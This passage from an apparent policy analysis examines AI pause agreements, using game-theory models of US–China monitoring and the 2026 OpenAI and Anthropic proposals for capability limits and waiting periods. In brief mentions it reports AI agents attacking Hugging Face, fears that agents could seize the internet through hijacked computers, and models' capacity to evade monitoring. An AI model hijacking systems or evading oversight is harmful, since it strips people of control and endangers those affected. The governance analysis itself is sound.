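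Detection helps only if it comes before the follower has caught up. Suppose that takes w months, and that inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they detect it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when

m = 0.383/w

If the follower can catch up in half the time, the countries need twice as much monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

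At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time it would need to catch up if it cheated, even though the capability gap stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
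| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from a race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. Slow governments also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after detecting a violation, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

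The countries can gain time by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both, so each government is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement extends cooperation to month 25.5.

Even when the agreement holds, monitoring provides limited protection. If monitoring were just strong enough to remove the incentive to cheat, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If both countries put everything they gained from cooperation into monitoring, they would catch only about half of attempts to cheat in time, even at the start of the pause.

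The threat to restart also has to be believable, which is close to Davidson's objection. Gan's payoffs assume that an open race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, in which case a leader would rather race than wait. If the chance is 80%, as in his takeoff model, the leader would rather let the follower win, so nothing deters cheating. After about six months, safety research lowers the risk enough for the leader to be willing to race, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also considers a lower risk, in which takeoff by one country at full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe. Governments then have less reason to agree to a pause, and cooperation lasts hardly any time. For a pause to last, governments therefore have to fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would rather lose than race.

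All these payoffs are illustrative. Gan considers each review date separately, but countries that expect to keep renewing an agreement might have more reason to comply. They might also race from the beginning, since mutual racing is a stable outcome throughout.

### Why near equality makes a pause harder

The follower in this example depends mostly on the leader's ideas. A follower with stronger research of its own would catch up much faster. If it were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is less than the 6.9 months an agreement needs, so the countries could never start one. If monitoring cost half as much, they would need only about 3.4 months and could start an agreement, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

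If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats takes the lead as soon as it starts. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. If a decisive lead is one worth 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4. If nine months' worth is enough, it can last until month 5.7, and if six is enough, the countries can't start an agreement.

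A gradual takeoff tends to produce this kind of near equality, which makes a joint pause harder to hold. Plan A would deliberately increase the equality to prevent any one company or country from having a monopoly. By 2040 in its scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the agreement. Davidson worries that China would be much more likely to win a race if the agreement broke down, and could end up as a global dictatorship.

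Compute also grows more slowly in Plan A than in Gan's example. After 2034 it grows by 25% to 100% a year, whereas Gan assumes that it quadruples every year. This would help, because the time to respond would shrink more slowly, but the main pause would begin with vastly more compute than Gan assumes. If a cheat needed only two weeks, monitoring would have to cost about a fifteenth as much as it does in his example. Live public logs might be that cheap, but inspectors would have to be sure that a country with millions of expert AIs couldn't fake them.

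### When self-interest favours a moratorium

A government might accept a pause without much enforcement if its fear of losing control of AI were strong enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Earlier work had already shown that competitors may neglect safety and so make a catastrophe more likely. The paper adds the explicit possibility that the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefits of winning.

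A simple example with two equal countries shows why that loss matters. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and each country loses C in a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is therefore better than a joint pause only if C is below about 2.3.

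If the other country is already racing, a country that pauses can't win but still faces its rival's 15% risk, so pausing is worth −0.15C. If it races too, adding a separate 15% risk of its own, racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28C. Pausing is then better only if C is above about 2.8. When C is between 2.3 and 2.8, each country prefers to do what the other does, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. Above 2.8, each country does best by pausing whatever the other does.

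Roussel and colleagues found the same three patterns in their fuller model, along with a fourth in which a confident leader pauses while a follower races for a small chance to overtake. Countries that were nearly level had the most to gain from a sprint and had to fear catastrophe more before they would pause. A pause was easier to sustain when the winner's prize was smaller or when there was more doubt that anyone could build superintelligence.

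The fear may be growing. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes, and both governments would have to be afraid. The model also treats a pause as completely safe and leaves out how each country would check that the other has paused, so it complements Gan's game. Greater fear of catastrophe reduces the temptation to cheat, but governments still need inspections to know what their rivals are doing.

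### Who develops AI after the restart

Plan A would keep several strong developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as recommending that multiple companies in multiple countries advance slowly and safely towards superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects AI to be an ordinary commodity at the 2035 ceiling. Many companies would sell similar models with public information about how they trained them, much as food labels list ingredients.

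The agreement would also restrict competition outside AI research. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years, even if they began equal. The agreement would therefore use tradable compute permits to limit each country's economy to one doubling a year, and would keep AI-driven industry in zones that all sides can inspect. This would remove much of the difference in growth rates that lets countries that spend less on people outcompete those that spend more, but it would do less about competition between firms in the same country. Governments would support people with a dividend from AI's profits, since only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

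Séb Krier objected that a small elite would end up deciding which research companies could do and how much compute the world could have. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the agreement creates no global central planner. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. The countries would still have to agree on the most important limits, so companies would have much less freedom to compete than they do now.

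In *AI 2040*, if people are confident around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Some countries choose their AIs' values, while others leave this to companies or individuals, and the AIs settle any conflicts by bargaining. The intelligence explosion then begins. In a comment on the scenario, one of its authors said that people should mostly hand the remaining philosophical questions to the AIs too, but admitted that making AIs competent enough to answer them might be very hard.

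Bargaining could prevent a war, but the outcome would still depend on how much power each side had. Countries and companies would therefore have a reason to increase their share of power before 2040, and they could keep competing afterwards unless the AIs could also enforce limits on competition. If the AIs jointly controlled the weapons and could stop anyone from building more powerful AI, they would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if many companies were still in business.

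*Pause at least after unipolarity* argues that a coalition with something like a worldwide monopoly on violence should pause for a long time, possibly centuries. Such a coalition would no longer have to restart for fear of a rival. Alexander likewise says that the restart comes soon after 2040 mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

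## The AI companies' own speed limits in late 2026

Plan A depends on two governments agreeing on how capable AI should be allowed to become. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that companies could begin to adopt without a treaty. Both want to keep takeoff gradual, but a limit that stops every company at the same point could also leave more of them equally strong.

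### How OpenAI came to propose a limit

Sam Altman argued in 2023 that an early start would make takeoff slower. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that takeoff had begun and would feel gradual to the people living through it. AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a larval version of recursive self-improvement. He didn't propose limiting this. He wanted developers to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country had too much of it.

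By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was much more worried. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), he thought AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help, and he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI.

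In November Pachocki suggested that developers slow down by agreeing on common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not crossing each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the general case for such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men wanted to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to make developers show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability.

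Altman and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, and thought every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

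The yearly limit that they and Ilya Sutskever suggested in 2023 would have let capability rise every year. Under the new proposal, the ceiling on capability would rise only as developers become more confident in their safeguards or as people become more capable themselves.

OpenAI has not said how high the first limit should be, what would happen to a company that crossed it, or which companies must join before it takes effect. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman pointed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. That agreement still leaves the companies to decide what the standards are.

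### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in September. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

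Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now that researchers had much better models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators first, then agree on limits with other companies in democratic countries, while governments tried to coordinate with China.

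On 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He accepted that commercial competition can make companies less careful, but thought it could also make them safer. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. He acknowledged that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

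The essay outlines a law with five parts. Three would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The fifth would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

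Amodei preferred these capability thresholds to limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. He wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic also adopted a much shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei called the wait an experiment. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000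 security issues.

### How much time the waits would gain

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

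Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought this estimate was slightly low. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims could be right, because a company can release its next model six weeks late while the rest of its research continues almost as usual.

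Lifland liked the waiting period but wanted a longer one. The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. He also objected that Amodei wouldn't adopt the longer wait until his competitors did. Häggström thought a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

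The effect of a waiting period also depends on which companies follow it. If Anthropic waits alone, it loses a few weeks to competitors who are already close. If every leading company waits equally long, they all slow down and the gaps between them should stay about the same. A ceiling, by contrast, stops the leader completely while its followers keep advancing.

### The dispute over perplexity

To enforce a ceiling, developers need a way to measure capability. Large language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

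loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a capability ceiling would be a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three problems with using it to set a limit.

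First, perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

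OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity is held fixed, open-weight models still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that also holds for closed models, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

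Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating.

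Thirdly, Kaplan thought a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He suggested also tracking how capable models are overall after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but companies may find them harder to agree on. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for instance, relied on data that the company mostly kept private. Perplexity is at least a single number, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could fairly easily measure it for every company's models on the same text. They support the limit despite its faults because companies could improve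 it once they had agreed to have one.

### How a common ceiling could gather developers

If every developer respects a ceiling that rises in small steps, with a serious test before each one, none can make a large jump, however many chips it has. But Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they couldn't yet use. Other developers might steal these algorithms, and if a company broke the limit or the limit were relaxed, capability could quickly return to near its original path.

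Spare compute would add to this. Under Gan's assumptions, a step that would have taken about five months before the ceiling would take less than three months after developers had waited at the ceiling for a year, even if they had stored no algorithms.

Followers would also catch up while the leader waited. The three leading American companies seemed to be within about four months of each other in late 2026, so all three would probably reach a ceiling that lasted for most of a year. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, Chinese companies might reach it too if it lasted a year or more. When the ceiling rose, several nearly equal developers could advance at the same time, each with more compute than before. This last step is an inference, because Larsen and colleagues describe stored progress and rapid catch-up but not several developers starting together.

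Whether companies move up together also depends on who has to meet the safety milestone. If each company can move up as soon as its own safeguards are good enough, the most careful one might go first. Companies would then have a strong reason to do safety research, and also to exaggerate its results. If the whole industry has to meet the milestone together, every company at the ceiling can move up at the same time.

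Developers at the limit may be less equal than they appear from their public models. The company that reached it first has had longer to collect unused algorithms, so it could pull ahead again when the limit rises. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well, which would make the next jump smaller. This would also shrink the leader's hidden advantage, reducing the first danger by making the developers more equal.

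Companies with nearly equal AI are probably less dangerous under a firm limit on capability than in an open race. A company that spends three extra months on testing can fall at most one step behind, because its rivals have to stop at the next limit. But companies with equally capable AI would still compete on price and speed, and they could gain an advantage by removing human supervisors, as companies do in Critch's Production Web. A long stay at one limit would give them more time to do this.

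OpenAI sees competition partly as protection, and said in its November statement that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes only for himself, argued for a balance in which no small group can dominate everyone else. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) shared the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments may stop needing their citizens. A balance among AI companies could stop any one of them from taking over, but it wouldn't keep governments dependent on their citizens.

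### Coverage, law and compute

The effect of pacing depends heavily on who joins. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, when Amodei first proposed pacing, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Their participation would cover much of the American frontier, but Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

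The proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. This would spare small companies a lot of work, but a follower could ignore the waiting period until it had nearly caught up. Extending the waiting period to every developer gaining quickly on the frontier would slow followers too, though foreign companies could still avoid it.

Companies may also need a law before they can coordinate. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law could let officials set the limits and check the safeguards, so companies wouldn't have to trust their competitors or judge their own work. Officials could raise the limits in small steps, but they would have to resist pressure from several companies that were all ready to proceed.

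Limits on compute could prevent the faster restart by holding developers to their original research speed, as in Gan's replay. Larsen and colleagues point out that these limits create another overhang, because companies could later move the other chips back to research. Only slower growth in the chip supply would keep this overhang small.

The form of the limit also affects how many companies are nearly equal. Suppose one company has four times as much compute as another and uses it equally well. If both may spend 5% of their compute on capability research, the larger company progresses about twice as fast under Gan's square-root rule. If both may use the same fixed number of chips, they progress at the same speed, and if they face only a capability ceiling, the smaller one eventually catches up. Limiting the share of compute would therefore slow takeoff without bringing every company to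 the same capability level, but would keep the largest company ahead.
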